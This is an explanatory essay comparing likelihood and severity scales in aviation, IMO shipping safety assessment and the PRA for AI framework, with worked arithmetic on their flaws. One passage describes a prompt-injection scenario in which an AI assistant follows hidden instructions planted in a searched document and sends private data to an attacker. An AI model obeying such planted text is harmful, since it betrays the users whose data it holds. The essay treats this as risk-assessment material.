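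Engineers calculate a one-in-a-billion failure rate from the failure rates of parts, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years, too long to observe on a single plane. In one of the FAA's worked examples, a catastrophe requires two failures. The first occurs at a rate of 1 per 10 million hours, so its probability on a 2.5-hour flight is 1 in 4 million. The second occurs at a rate of 4 per million hours but can go unnoticed for 1,000 hours, so its probability is 4 in 1,000. Multiplying the two gives 1 in a billion. The design still breaks a separate rule that limits the probability of such a hidden failure to 1 in 1,000.

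Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the two failures are independent, which they were not for the pumps that shared a power supply. The FAA therefore tells engineers to look for events that could cause both failures at once, including bird strikes, burst tyres, leaking fluids and maintenance errors. Overlooking a common cause could make the true probability thousands of times higher than the calculated one, an error larger than the width of any band.

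### Counting ships and years

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has a scale with true factor-of-ten steps. The scale is part of Formal Safety Assessment, a procedure IMO members use to judge whether a proposed safety rule would be worth its cost. The United Kingdom proposed the procedure in 1993, and IMO committees approved the first guidelines for it in 2002, according to *Proposals for increasing the visibility of Formal Safety Assessment at IMO* (2026) by IACS, an association of the societies that inspect and classify ships.

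The table below follows Germany and IACS's *Revisions to the FSA Guidelines* (2024), which proposed the missing wording for levels 2, 4 and 6. The exposure unit is the ship-year, one ship operating for one year.

| Frequency index | Name | How often the event is likely to occur | Events per ship-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Frequent | Once a month on one ship | 10 |
| 6 | Highly probable | Once a year on one ship | 1 |
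| 5 | Reasonably probable | Once a year in a fleet of 10 | 0.1 |
| 4 | Probable | Once a year in a fleet of 100 | 0.01 |
| 3 | Rare | Once a year in a fleet of 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 2 | Remote | Once a year in a fleet of 10,000 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | Extremely remote | Once in 20 years in a world fleet of 5,000 | 0.00001 |

Germany and IACS also proposed a formula for calculating the index directly, where F is the number of events per ship-year:

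FI = 6 + log₁₀(F)

This is Ritchie's score subtracted from 6, so higher numbers mean more frequent events. F is a rate, so unlike a probability it can be greater than 1, as it is at level 7.

The fleet sizes make good reference examples for people in shipping. A safety manager who has run 100 ships for ten years has 1,000 ship-years of experience and should have seen a level 3 event about once. The arithmetic is easy to check. At level 1, one event among 5,000 ships over 20 years is one event in 100,000 ship-years, or a rate of 0.00001 per ship-year.

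Some levels also have a description based on the life of a ship, and two of these are wrong by roughly a factor of ten. The proposal describes a level 4 event as likely to occur during a ship's life, but at 1 in 100 a year, the chance over 20 years is only 18%. It describes a level 3 event as likely in the total life of "several similar ships", but the expected rate is one event in 50 ships' lifetimes. An assessor who relied on these descriptions could easily rate a hazard one level too low. For example, an accident that is likely during a ship's life, at 1 in 20 a year, belongs in level 5 rather than level 4.

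The category names don't mean the same thing in the two industries. A ship-year contains about 8,800 hours, so one event in 100,000 ship-years is roughly one in 900 million hours. "Extremely remote" in shipping is therefore close to the threshold for "extremely improbable" in aviation.

### Adding the scores

For severity, IMO's table uses equivalent deaths. A minor injury counts as 0.01 of a death and scores 1, a severe injury counts as 0.1 and scores 2, a single death scores 3, and ten deaths score 4. Germany and IACS proposed a formula for this index as well, where S is the number of equivalent deaths:

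SI = 3 + log₁₀(S)

The risk index is the sum of the two:

RI = FI + SI = 9 + log₁₀(F × S)

A fire that kills ten people and happens once a year in a fleet of 1,000 ships has a frequency index of 3 and a severity index of 4, so its risk index is 7. Multiplying the frequency by the loss gives 0.001 × 10, or 0.01 deaths per ship-year. The logarithm of 0.01 is −2, and adding 9 gives 7 again. The results match because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers, as in Ritchie's example of lightning on a birthday. The constants 3, 6 and 9 only shift the scores to convenient values.

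An accident that causes one severe injury and happens once a year in a fleet of ten ships also scores 7 (5 for frequency plus 2 for severity). For both hazards, the expected harm is equivalent to one death per 100 ship-years. Each additional point on the risk index means ten times as much expected harm.

An expected loss, unlike a rating such as "medium", can be converted into a budget. Germany and IACS proposed that a safety measure should normally count as worthwhile if it costs no more than $8.7 million per death averted, up from $3 million. A measure that eliminated a hazard with a risk index of 7 could cost up to $87,000 per ship per year and still meet that limit.

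The risk index gives no extra weight to very large accidents. A disaster that kills 1,000 people once in 100,000 ship-years has a frequency index of 1 and a severity index of 6, so its risk index is the same as the fire's. Many people would consider the disaster worse than a hundred fires that together kill as many people. Risk analysts can account for this with an FN diagram, which plots how often accidents kill at least a given number of people.

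Aviation regulators set a separate probability limit for each severity class instead of adding risks together across classes. A plane with very few minor faults therefore still fails the standard if a catastrophe is too likely.

### The hundredfold cell

Assessors usually pick whole numbers from the tables, which loses a lot of information. A cell in a risk matrix with factor-of-ten steps might cover frequencies from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 and losses from one to ten deaths. The largest risk in the cell (0.01 × 10) is then a hundred times the smallest (0.001 × 1). In an article for BCS, the British professional body for IT, the consultant Mike Barwise calls this range far too wide for managers to set priorities.

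Whole numbers can also put risks in the wrong order. Here are two imaginary ship hazards, with each index rounded to the nearest whole number:

| | Events per ship-year | Deaths per event | Expected deaths per ship-year | FI + SI, rounded | Risk index without rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard A | 0.003 | 30 | 0.09 | 3 + 4 = 7 | 7.95 |
| Hazard B | 0.004 | 4 | 0.016 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 7.20 |

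Hazard B has the higher rating, although hazard A kills more than five times as many people. Both of A's indices were rounded down, and both of B's were rounded up. Rounding can shift each index by up to half a point, so it can shift their sum by up to a whole point in either direction. If the assessor chose the right levels, a difference of two points or more therefore shows which hazard is worse, but a one-point difference doesn't.

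The formulas proposed by Germany and IACS remove the rounding that causes this error, but they help only if the assessor has a specific figure to put into them. If the assessor can say only that a fire is somewhere between a 1-in-1,000 and a 1-in-100 event, the formulas don't reduce that tenfold uncertainty about its frequency.

The best-known criticism of risk matrices is *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, a 2008 article by the risk analyst Tony Cox. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk management practitioner, summarises its main points. Cox showed that a matrix can give identical ratings to very different risks, and can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. If the more likely hazards tend to be less severe, the ratings can be worse than random.

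A two-by-two matrix is enough to show how a rating could do worse than a coin toss. Suppose a company divides likelihood at 50% and loss at $500,000. It rates a hazard "medium" if it is above the line on one axis and "low" if it is below the line on both.

| Hazard | Chance | Loss | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40% | $400,000 | $160,000 | Low |
| Y | 60% | $100,000 | $60,000 | Medium |
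| Z | 10% | $600,000 | $60,000 | Medium |

The matrix ranks Y and Z above X, although X has by far the largest expected loss. It gets both comparisons wrong, whereas a coin toss would get one right on average. This happens because Y and Z are each extreme on one axis and small on the other, and the extreme value raises their rank. Eight to Late points out that such hazards are quite common, because many situations mix frequent small losses with rare large ones.

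Shipping's index is less vulnerable to this. On logarithmic axes, all hazards with the same expected loss lie on a straight diagonal line, and the sum of the two indices is constant along that line. Hazard Z, with a chance of 10%, would have a lower frequency score that roughly offset its higher severity score. But if most hazards lie close to the same diagonal, their true risks differ by less than the width of a cell, and their order depends largely on rounding.

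### What practitioners answer

Julian Talbot accepts that matrices have many limitations and that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings with them, but defends them because they give timely results in a workshop with a good facilitator and present complicated data compactly. These are real advantages, but they don't address Cox's criticism, because a workshop can still quickly produce a clear matrix that ranks risks in the wrong order.

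Julian Talbot later replied that the article's only table of consequences is a poor example, and that the article groups probabilities without describing what each likelihood level means. This is a fair objection to part of the argument, because clear descriptions like IMO's fleet sizes should help assessors choose the right level. But it doesn't affect the ranking errors, because the index put the imaginary hazards A and B in the wrong order even though both were in the right levels and their frequencies and deaths were known exactly.

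The critics' alternatives also have problems. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for fully quantitative assessment, with ranges of values and probability distributions instead of levels. That is clearly better where the data exist. Barwise would prefer an ordinary likelihood scale from 0 to 100%, which suits business risks of 5% or 40% but squeezes everything below 1 in 1,000 into the bottom 0.1% of the scale.

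Barwise argues more convincingly that likelihood tables often count events per year even where time has little to do with the risk. A golfer who gets a hole in one on one drive in fifty has a 2% chance per drive, however often the golfer plays. A "once in ten years" label would be wrong as soon as the golfer started playing more. Such a label can also lead people to ignore the event in a one-year project, as though it could not happen until ten years after the assessment. Counting events per ship-year or flight hour avoids some of this trouble because these units rise with the number of ships and the amount of flying.

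How serious Cox's criticism is depends on what happens after the ranking. In Formal Safety Assessment, the matrix only helps to sort hazards in the first step, and a quantitative risk analysis follows. Germany and IACS proposed that assessors could skip the ranking if every relevant hazard goes on to the second step. A wrong rating then does little harm, but it does much more if the matrix is the whole assessment, or if a low rating means that nobody looks at the hazard again.

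Even so, matrices remain popular for harms with far less data than shipwrecks. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) "strongly recommended" them to the companies building the most advanced AI systems, for comparing risks and setting priorities. Wisakanto and colleagues' AI framework also combines likelihood and severity levels in a matrix.

### Checking the levels against the record

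Assessors in aviation and shipping can correct wrong estimates because they have long records of what went wrong across thousands of similar aircraft and ships. A world fleet of 5,000 ships should have about 50 accidents a year of any type correctly rated level 4, and about five of any type correctly rated level 3. If assessors rated a type of accident at level 3 and 40 happened in one year, they would know the rating was too low.

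The check weakens with each step down the scale. The same fleet should have one level 2 accident every two years and one level 1 accident every 20, so a few years without an accident are almost no help in deciding which level is right. Germany and IACS note that extremely remote events need larger samples or longer observation, which are often unavailable. They proposed telling assessors not to discard a possible catastrophe just because it has a very low frequency and no historical data.

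Longer observation can also make the data less relevant. Over 20 years, shipbuilders change their designs and regulators change the rules, so the oldest records may describe ships that nobody builds any more. Germany and IACS wanted assessors to consider whether recent changes in regulation, design, operation or construction had made the historical data less valid.

The records are also incomplete. IACS's *Comments on the report of the Experts Group on Formal Safety Assessment* (2022) calls under-reporting of accidents an important problem. For this reason, Germany and IACS proposed that a risk model should normally give a higher figure than the historical data do. Coarse levels limit the effect of under-reporting. If half of all accidents go unreported, the frequency index is only 0.3 too low, and if nine in ten go unreported, it is a full level too low.

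Bulk carriers, which carry loose cargo such as grain or ore, are the best example of the whole process working. Around 2000, several governments and IACS submitted safety studies of these ships to IMO, and the studies' recommendations influenced the rules. According to IACS, later studies by France, Germany and others showed that the risk had fallen as the original studies predicted. IACS has an interest in the procedure's reputation, but accident records could have proved the prediction wrong.

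A new kind of vehicle has no accident record. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that EASA plans to apply the limit of one failure per billion flight hours to electric air taxis that carry passengers over cities. Regulators derived that limit from the accident rate of the 1960s and assumed that a large aircraft has 100 dangerous failure conditions. Air taxis may have more or fewer, and they will have to fly for many years before their accident record can show whether the limit was strict enough.

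## The likelihood table in the Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI framework

Wisakanto and colleagues' framework is meant for rating the worst harms that people fear from AI models, none of which has ever happened. Developers may also replace a model within months, which leaves less time to build up an accident record than an air taxi will have in service. The framework adapts probabilistic risk assessment, a method that nuclear and aerospace engineers use to estimate the chance of an accident by tracing how smaller failures could lead to it. The framework comes from the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, a US nonprofit project, which also offers a spreadsheet workbook for carrying out an assessment.

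### What assessors rate

Assessors rate scenarios, which are chains of events leading from a feature of an AI system to a real-world harm. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker plants a document containing hidden instructions among the files that an AI assistant searches. The assistant reads the document while answering a routine question, follows the instructions and sends private data to the attacker.

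Assessors find scenarios by working through a list of the system's "aspects", which include its capabilities (such as planning), its knowledge of risky fields (such as biology), the access it has (such as an internet connection) and the parts of society it could affect. They imagine each aspect at the highest level plausible for that system, leave everything else unchanged, and ask what harms become possible. They consider harms caused by the system's skill at dangerous tasks as well as by poor performance on useful ones.

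The workbook is for developers, outside evaluators, auditors and oversight bodies. One person can do an assessment, but Wisakanto and colleagues strongly recommend a team. Assessments can range from a quick scan of broad groups of aspects to a detailed study of each aspect. For most purposes they suggest a middle option, in which assessors rate the groups and also consider how aspects could combine to cause harm.

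One version of the paper includes no time period among the details that assessors record about the system, while another adds an "assessment time frame". The likelihood table is identical in both. The release list on the PRA for AI website shows few changes to the workbook. The first version came out in October 2024, and an update to the workflow and report card followed that November. The next version, listed as expected in June 2025, was to add a more detailed list of hazards. These entries include no change to the likelihood levels.

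### Nine likelihood levels

The scale runs from LL-8, the most likely level, down to LL-0. Each level has two reference examples, one of which is in the table below.

| Level | Probability | A reference example |
|---|---|---|
| LL-8 | 1 in 10 to certain | Rolling a 6 with one die |
| LL-7 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | Seven heads in a row |
| LL-6 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | A mediocre bowler bowls a perfect game |
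| LL-5 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | A natural pregnancy results in triplets |
| LL-4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | A random person is albino |
| LL-3 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | A royal flush on the initial deal |
| LL-2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | Twenty heads in a row |
| LL-1 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | A major lottery jackpot with one ticket |
| LL-0 | Below 1 in 1 trillion | Creating a perpetual motion machine |

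Some of the examples in the table don't have the odds their level implies. Their odds are also for different units, such as rolls, people, pregnancies and tickets. The table gives odds per attempt, but the main text defines a likelihood level as the chance that the harm happens within the assessment period. These definitions agree only if there is one attempt in the period.

Attackers can make many attempts to misuse a widely used AI system. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 200,000 chance of causing a certain harm, which is LL-3. If people make 10,000 independent attempts in a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 4.9%, which is LL-7. Wisakanto and colleagues tell assessors to consider how many opportunities the period contains, so a careful assessor would choose LL-7. Someone who hurried and compared only a single attempt with a royal flush would rate the harm four levels too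 low.

The broad bands avoid false precision and save work. Assessors don't have to give an error range for every estimate, a task Wisakanto and colleagues call "grueling", because the width of the band serves as the range.

The drawback is that each level spans a factor of ten, however good the evidence is. An assessor with a year of misuse reports might know a probability to within a factor of two, while one guessing about a future model might be unsure between LL-6 and LL-3. Both have to choose one level, and the second assessor's much greater doubt goes into the written notes. Wisakanto and colleagues list error bars as a subject for future research.

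They also criticise the safety policies of AI companies for sorting complicated risks into coarse categories that hide differences in severity. The same criticism could apply to LL-0 to LL-8, but these levels at least have numerical limits, so two assessors who disagree about a level are disagreeing about a probability and can compare their evidence for it.

Another argument in the paper is that precision matters less for global catastrophes, because even a very small chance of one means a large expected harm. For a harm that would kill 500 million people, a likelihood of 1 in 1,000 means 500,000 expected deaths, and 1 in 100,000 means 5,000. Either figure is a good reason to take the harm seriously, but the difference matters when deciding how much to spend on preventing it. At the $8.7 million per death that Germany and IACS proposed for ships, the justified spending would be about $4.4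 trillion at the higher likelihood and $44 billion at the lower.

### Six severity levels

| Level | Name | Deaths | Damage | An example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSL-1 | Marginal but non-trivial | 1+ | $10 million+ | A bad multi-car crash |
| HSL-2 | Tragic | 20+ | $200 million+ | A plane crash |
| HSL-3 | Severe | 700+ | $7 billion+ | The 9/11 attacks |
| HSL-4 | Devastating | 40,000+ | $40 billion+ | The Iraq War |
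| HSL-5 | Extreme | 3.5 million+ | $35 trillion+ | The Second World War |
| HSL-6 | Globally catastrophic | 500 million+ | $400 trillion+ | A third world war |

The full table also has rows for unemployment, environmental damage, social disruption and other effects, so assessors can rate harms that cause no deaths.

The numbers of deaths come from the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. Wisakanto and colleagues start at 21 and multiply by the next numbers in turn:

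21
21 × 34 = 714
714 × 55 = 39,270
39,270 × 89 = 3,495,030
3,495,030 × 144 = 503,284,320

After rounding, these are the thresholds for HSL-2 to HSL-6. The steps grow because, according to the paper, the effects of AI can cascade through society to very different scales. This justifies wide steps at the top, but not these particular numbers. Wisakanto and colleagues chose the starting point because it gave practical levels.

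The severity levels are much wider than the likelihood levels. HSL-1 spans a factor of 20 in deaths and HSL-5 a factor of about 140, so a pandemic that killed 4 million people would get the same severity level as one that killed 400 million.

In the first three levels, one death corresponds to $10 million in the damage column, close to the figure proposed for ships. At that rate, HSL-4 should start at $400 billion, so the printed $40 billion is probably an error. Under the printed threshold, a cyberattack that does $50 billion of damage and kills nobody is HSL-4, but at $10 million per death it is equivalent to only 5,000 deaths, which is HSL-3. The unemployment row has a more obvious error, since HSL-4 requires 12 million people out of work but HSL-5 requires only 15,000.

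### Rating one scenario

Few people could say offhand how likely an AI system is to cause a particular disaster. Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors split the scenario into steps and estimate a conditional probability for each. Their simplified formula is:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused | exists) × P(harm occurs | misused)

The vertical bar means "given that", so the second term is the chance of misuse if the system has the capability.

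In an invented example, a team assesses a three-step scenario over one year. A criminal group uses an AI model to break into a hospital network, the group shuts down the systems that emergency wards rely on, and the shutdown causes at least 20 deaths. The team rates each step LL-7, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, given the steps before it.

The product lies between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 1,000, so the scenario could be LL-3, LL-4 or LL-5, even though the team agreed on every step. At least 20 deaths is HSL-2, and the risk table scores HSL-2 harms at those likelihood levels as 1, 2 and 3.

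LL-4 is the natural choice. If each step's probability is equally likely to fall anywhere in its band on a logarithmic scale, and the errors in the three steps are independent, the product has a two-thirds chance of being in LL-4 and a one-sixth chance of being in each of the other two levels. But errors in an assessment are often related. A team that overestimates hospital security will probably underestimate the likelihood of both the first and second steps. Related errors like these make the extreme levels more likely than they are in this calculation.

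Teams can also bias the result when they combine the steps. Using the top of each band, which seems cautious, gives 1 in 1,000 for the hospital scenario, while the average under the same assumptions is about 1 in 17,000. With six steps instead of three, this method would overstate the average nearly 300-fold.

A simple remedy is to keep numbers for the steps and convert only the final product into a level. Some steps will have evidence for a number. The paper gives the example of a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, getting past a safety filter in 30% of its attempts. An assessor could use that figure as partial evidence for the step in which someone bypasses the safeguards, after considering how closely the test resembled real attacks. If the first hospital step had a probability of 30% and the others stayed between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, the product would lie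 between about 1 in 33,000 and 1 in 330. This range is ten times narrower than before, but it still spans three levels, LL-4 to LL-6, because it starts and ends partway through a level.

Evidence that a system can't do something is harder to use. Wisakanto and colleagues allow assessors to choose a low level if tests show that the system lacks a capability the scenario requires. But they also argue that tests show only the least a system can do, because they expect that testers will usually fail to draw out its full abilities. A system's failure on a test can therefore lower an estimate, but it is weak support for lowering it to 1 in 1 million. To justify an estimate that low, an assessor would need to know how often systems that failed similar tests later turned out to have the capability.

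Splitting a scenario into steps also makes it more specific. The hospital calculation, for example, leaves out the possibility that criminals could cause deaths by changing patients' records instead of shutting anything down. It gives the probability of only one route to the harm, so the team needs to rate the other routes as separate scenarios.

### Reading the risk table

The workbook looks up each pair of levels in a risk matrix, which gives a risk level from 0 to 9.

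| | HSL-1 | HSL-2 | HSL-3 | HSL-4 | HSL-5 | HSL-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LL-8 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| LL-7 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| LL-6 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| LL-5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| LL-4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| LL-3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| LL-2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| LL-1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| LL-0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the likelihood and severity scores, as in shipping, wouldn't work here because one severity step can mean 20 times as many deaths or 140 times as many. But multiplying each likelihood level's lower limit by each severity level's lower limit shows how closely the table follows expected deaths.

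| Risk level | Expected deaths, from the lower limits |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.01 to 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.2 to 4 |
| 6 | 5 to 350 |
| 7 | 70 to 5,000 |
| 8 | 4,000 to 500,000 |
| 9 | 350,000 to 50 million |

A higher risk level generally means more expected deaths, usually by a factor of ten or more, but the ranges overlap, so some pairs are in the wrong order. For example, a globally catastrophic harm at LL-6 has a lower limit of 500,000 expected deaths (500 million × 1/1,000) and a risk level of 8, while an extreme harm at LL-8 has a lower limit of 350,000 (3.5 million × 1/10) and a risk level of 9.

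This reversal is less serious than it looks because it depends on using the lower limits. The order is correct at the upper limits, where the LL-6 harm would be a 1 in 100 chance of killing everyone on Earth, or about 80 million expected deaths, and the LL-8 harm would be certain to kill 500 million. The size of the cells is a bigger problem. An extreme harm at LL-8 could mean anything from 350,000 to 500 million expected deaths, a range of more than a thousandfold, whereas the shipping cell in the earlier example covered a hundredfold. Cox's criticism of risk matrices therefore applies more strongly here, and a one-point difference between two AI scenarios is weak evidence about which is worse.

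### The gap above LL-0

Wisakanto and colleagues describe each likelihood level as a factor of ten from its neighbours. This is true from LL-8 to LL-1, which ends at 1 in 100 million. But LL-0 starts at 1 in 1 trillion, so no level covers the four orders of magnitude between those two values.

The choice between LL-1 and LL-0 matters most for the worst harms. In the globally catastrophic column, going from LL-1 to LL-0 changes the risk level from 6 to 0, while no other step between neighbouring likelihood levels changes it by more than one point.

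If an assessor puts the chance of a globally catastrophic harm, with at least 500 million deaths, at 1 in 1 billion, the expected number of deaths is at least 0.5. Elsewhere in the table, that corresponds to a 4 or a 5. At 1 in 1 trillion, the same calculation would give a 2 or a 3. But the assessor can enter only a 6 or a 0 on the form. Choosing the nearer level on the logarithmic scale would give a 6 for anything more likely than 1 in 10 billion and a 0 for anything less likely.

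Multiplying the probabilities of individual steps can easily produce numbers in this gap. A scenario with five steps, each with a probability of 1 in 100, has an overall probability of exactly 1 in 10 billion. A small change to the probability of any step would then determine whether the most severe kind of harm appears near the top of the report or is left out.

LL-0 seems to be for harms that can't happen, since its two reference examples are a perpetual motion machine and anything "provably impossible". On a sensible reading, an assessor who can't prove that a harm is impossible should choose LL-1. This errs on the side of caution. It also fits the available evidence, because it is hard to imagine what would show that a new AI system's chance of causing a catastrophe is 1 in 1 billion and not 1 in 50 million. Instructing assessors to use LL-1 for everything between the two levels would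 remove the ambiguity, as would extending LL-1 down to 1 in 1 trillion.

### The highest estimate and the worst scenario

Team members first rate each scenario separately. If their ratings differ a lot, they compare their reasons and may revise their ratings. Wisakanto and colleagues adapted this procedure from the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see the group's answers and reasons, and then estimate again. If differences remain, the team uses the highest estimate to avoid underestimating the risk. Similarly, in *3. Inherent risk assessment*, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency tells those assessing government agencies' use of AI to choose the higher rating if they are uncertain or disagree.

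Keeping the highest estimate means that a risk noticed by only one assessor still counts. But it also keeps the largest upward error, which tends to grow with the size of the team. If assessors' errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one likelihood level, the highest of three estimates will be about 0.8 levels too high on average, and the highest of ten about 1.5 levels too high. Discussion should reduce this effect by correcting some of the errors. Even so, a company that doubled the size of its team could see its assessed risk levels rise without any change in its AI system.

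The workbook also takes a maximum when it combines scenarios. Each group of aspects gets the risk level of its worst scenario, and the report card shows the highest level in the whole assessment. Wisakanto and colleagues chose this over averaging because many minor scenarios would dilute a serious one. Adding nine trivial scenarios to one disaster would lower the average risk level without making the disaster any less likely.

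A maximum has the opposite fault, since it ignores how many serious scenarios there are. Imagine fifty independent scenarios, each an extreme harm with a probability of 1 in 2,000 during the assessment period. Every one is LL-5 and has a risk level of 6, so the report card shows a 6. The chance that at least one of them happens is:

1 − (1 − 1/2,000)⁵⁰ ≈ 2.5%

The combined likelihood of the 50 scenarios is about 1 in 40, or LL-7, which is two levels above any single scenario. An extreme harm at LL-7 has a risk level of 8. If the developer eliminated 49 of the 50 scenarios, the overall risk would fall by about 98%, but the report card would still show a risk level of 6.

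Adding up the probabilities can overstate the total risk, because AI scenarios are often related. All fifty might depend on the same event, such as thieves copying the model. If they always happened together or not at all, the chance of at least one would be 1 in 2,000. The true figure for any set of scenarios lies between the largest single probability and the sum, and here those limits are two levels apart. The hazards on the framework's list also overlap on purpose, to make assessors less likely to miss something, so a simple sum could count the same harm several times.

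An AI assessor could instead set a limit on the total chance of any extreme harm, as aviation regulators did, and check whether the scenarios' combined probability is below it. This would require estimating how much the scenarios overlap, but even a rough estimate would be better than leaving out 49 of the 50 scenarios.

The workbook keeps the information needed for such a check in a separate table, which counts the scenarios in each cell of the matrix, and a log, which records the reasoning behind every rating. According to PRA for AI's *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, users always review the report card together with these documents. A reader who did so would see fifty entries in the same cell, which a manager looking only at the top number would miss.

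Using the assessors' highest estimate tends to overstate the risk of each scenario, while using only the worst scenario understates the combined risk. The first error depends on the number of assessors and the second on the number of scenarios, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

A detailed assessment will usually find more scenarios than a quick scan, and its worst scenario will tend to be worse. The workbook therefore gives each assessment a code that records its depth, the version of the method and whether a team or one person did it. Readers can compare two AI systems properly only if their assessments have matching codes.

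### What the ratings depend on

Wisakanto and colleagues write that the framework's risk levels will be imprecise and "may not be perfectly reproducible", especially for rare or unprecedented harms. They also note that people have trouble telling different low probabilities apart, as the insurance experiments showed. They add that a thorough assessment takes a lot of time and expertise, and that outside assessors may not get the access they need to a company's model.

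Their defence is that an assessor has to write down the steps, evidence and assumptions behind each rating, so others can find the weak points and argue about them. This is an advantage over just calling a risk "plausible". In the hospital scenario, a security expert could point out that the estimate for the second step is far too low, and the team could correct it without starting again. But written reasons don't make a rating accurate, and two teams could document their work equally well and still give ratings three levels apart.

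The paper reports that risk experts reviewed the framework and particularly liked how it splits up scenarios and records uncertainty. Finding out whether different teams reach similar ratings will take experiments, which the paper leaves to future work. The simplest would be to give several teams the same AI system and compare their results.

Wisakanto and colleagues warn that bad incentives could seriously distort the ratings. A developer assessing its own model has an incentive to find it safe, and broad levels make this easier to do, because slightly reducing an estimate that is just above a boundary can lower the risk level.

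The reviewers also suggested calibration exercises to show assessors, before they start, how well their stated probabilities match real outcomes. Without such practice, assessors rely more on the examples in the tables. PRA for AI's *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk* acknowledges that these examples could cause anchoring and make assessors less likely to consider unusual scenarios.

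## Do the table's dice, card and lottery examples have the odds it gives them?

The AI framework's likelihood table has two reference examples at each level from LL-8 to LL-1, sixteen in all. Six are at the right level, seven are at the wrong level, and the other three could be either, depending on which country's figures, which lottery or which scientific estimate an assessor uses. The LL-0 examples, such as a perpetual motion machine, are impossible, so they have no odds to check.

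The odds for coins, dice, cards and lotteries below are exact. The lightning figure comes from the US National Weather Service, and the remaining figures are rough. Triplets, lightning and the asteroid are close enough to a boundary that a modest error would change their level.

| Level in the table | Example | Actual odds | Basis | Correct level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LL-8 | A 6 with one die | 1 in 6 | 1/6 | LL-8 |
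| LL-8 | A home run by a major league baseball player in one at-bat | about 1 in 30 | League average | LL-7 |
| LL-7 | Seven heads in a row | 1 in 128 | (1/2)⁷ | LL-6 |
| LL-7 | 14 free throws in a row by a professional basketball player | about 1 in 32 | 0.78¹⁴ | LL-7 |
| LL-6 | Two 6s with two dice, three times in a row | 1 in 46,656 | (1/36)³ | LL-4 |
| LL-6 | A perfect game by a mediocre bowler | 1 in 11,500 at best | Commonly quoted estimate | LL-4 or lower |
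| LL-5 | Triplets from a natural pregnancy | about 1 in 8,000 | (1/89)² | LL-5 |
| LL-5 | A straight flush on the initial deal | 1 in 72,193 | 36/2,598,960 | LL-4 |
| LL-4 | A random person is albino | about 1 in 17,000 to 20,000 | Europe and North America | LL-4 |
| LL-4 | Four of a kind in poker | 1 in 4,165 | 624/2,598,960 | LL-5 |
| LL-3 | A royal flush on the initial deal | 1 in 649,740 | 4/2,598,960 | LL-3 |
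| LL-3 | A hole-in-one by an amateur golfer in one game | about 1 in 3,000 | Four chances at 1 in 12,500 | LL-5 |
| LL-2 | Lightning strikes a random person in a year | 1 in 1.2 million | 270 in 330 million (US) | LL-2 in the US |
| LL-2 | Twenty heads in a row | 1 in 1,048,576 | (1/2)²⁰ | LL-2 |
| LL-1 | A dinosaur-killing asteroid hits Earth in a given year | about 1 in 100 million | Long-run average | On the edge of LL-1 |
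| LL-1 | A major lottery jackpot with one ticket | 1 in 45 million (UK Lotto) or 1 in 292 million (Powerball) | Number of possible tickets | LL-1 or none |

LL-6 is the only level where both examples are wrong.

### Coins, dice and cards

Seven of the examples use only coins, dice or cards, so anyone can work out their odds exactly. Four of the seven are at the wrong level.

The table uses seven heads in a row as an example of LL-7, but the chance is 1 in 128, slightly below the level's minimum of 1 in 100. Six heads, at 1 in 64, would fit.

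The dice example at LL-6 is much further outside its level. The chance of a double six is 1 in 36, so the chance of three in a row is 1 in 36 × 36 × 36, or 1 in 46,656. That is about 47 times less likely than the least likely event LL-6 covers. Three 6s in a row with a single die would be 1 in 216, well inside the level, so the second die may have been a mistake.

A 52-card deck has 2,598,960 different five-card poker hands. Four of them are royal flushes (ten to ace, all in one suit). Each suit has ten runs of five consecutive cards, which makes 40 straight flushes, or 36 without the royal ones. Four of a kind can be any of 13 ranks with any of the 48 remaining cards, which makes 624 hands.

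A straight flush is therefore 17 times rarer than four of a kind, but the table puts it one level higher. Each would be correct in the other's place, so someone probably swapped them. Poker players could spot this without any arithmetic, because a straight flush beats four of a kind. An assessor also couldn't place a harm that seems less likely than four of a kind but more likely than a straight flush, because the table would put it both below LL-4 and above LL-5.

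The odds also depend on the type of poker, and no single set of rules makes all three poker examples right. In Texas hold'em, players make their best five-card hand from seven cards, and a straight flush has odds of about 1 in 3,600, which would fit LL-5. But four of a kind is then about 1 in 600 (LL-6), and a royal flush is about 1 in 31,000 (LL-4). The words "on the initial deal" also point to five-card poker, since hold'em players start with only two cards.

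### Sport, births and asteroids

Major league players hit a home run in about one at-bat in 30. Even Mark McGwire, one of the most prolific home run hitters in history, hit 583 in 6,187 at-bats, or 1 in 10.6, which is just outside LL-8. Barry Bonds was within LL-8 in 2001, with 73 home runs in 476 at-bats, but that was the record season and isn't typical of "a major league baseball player".

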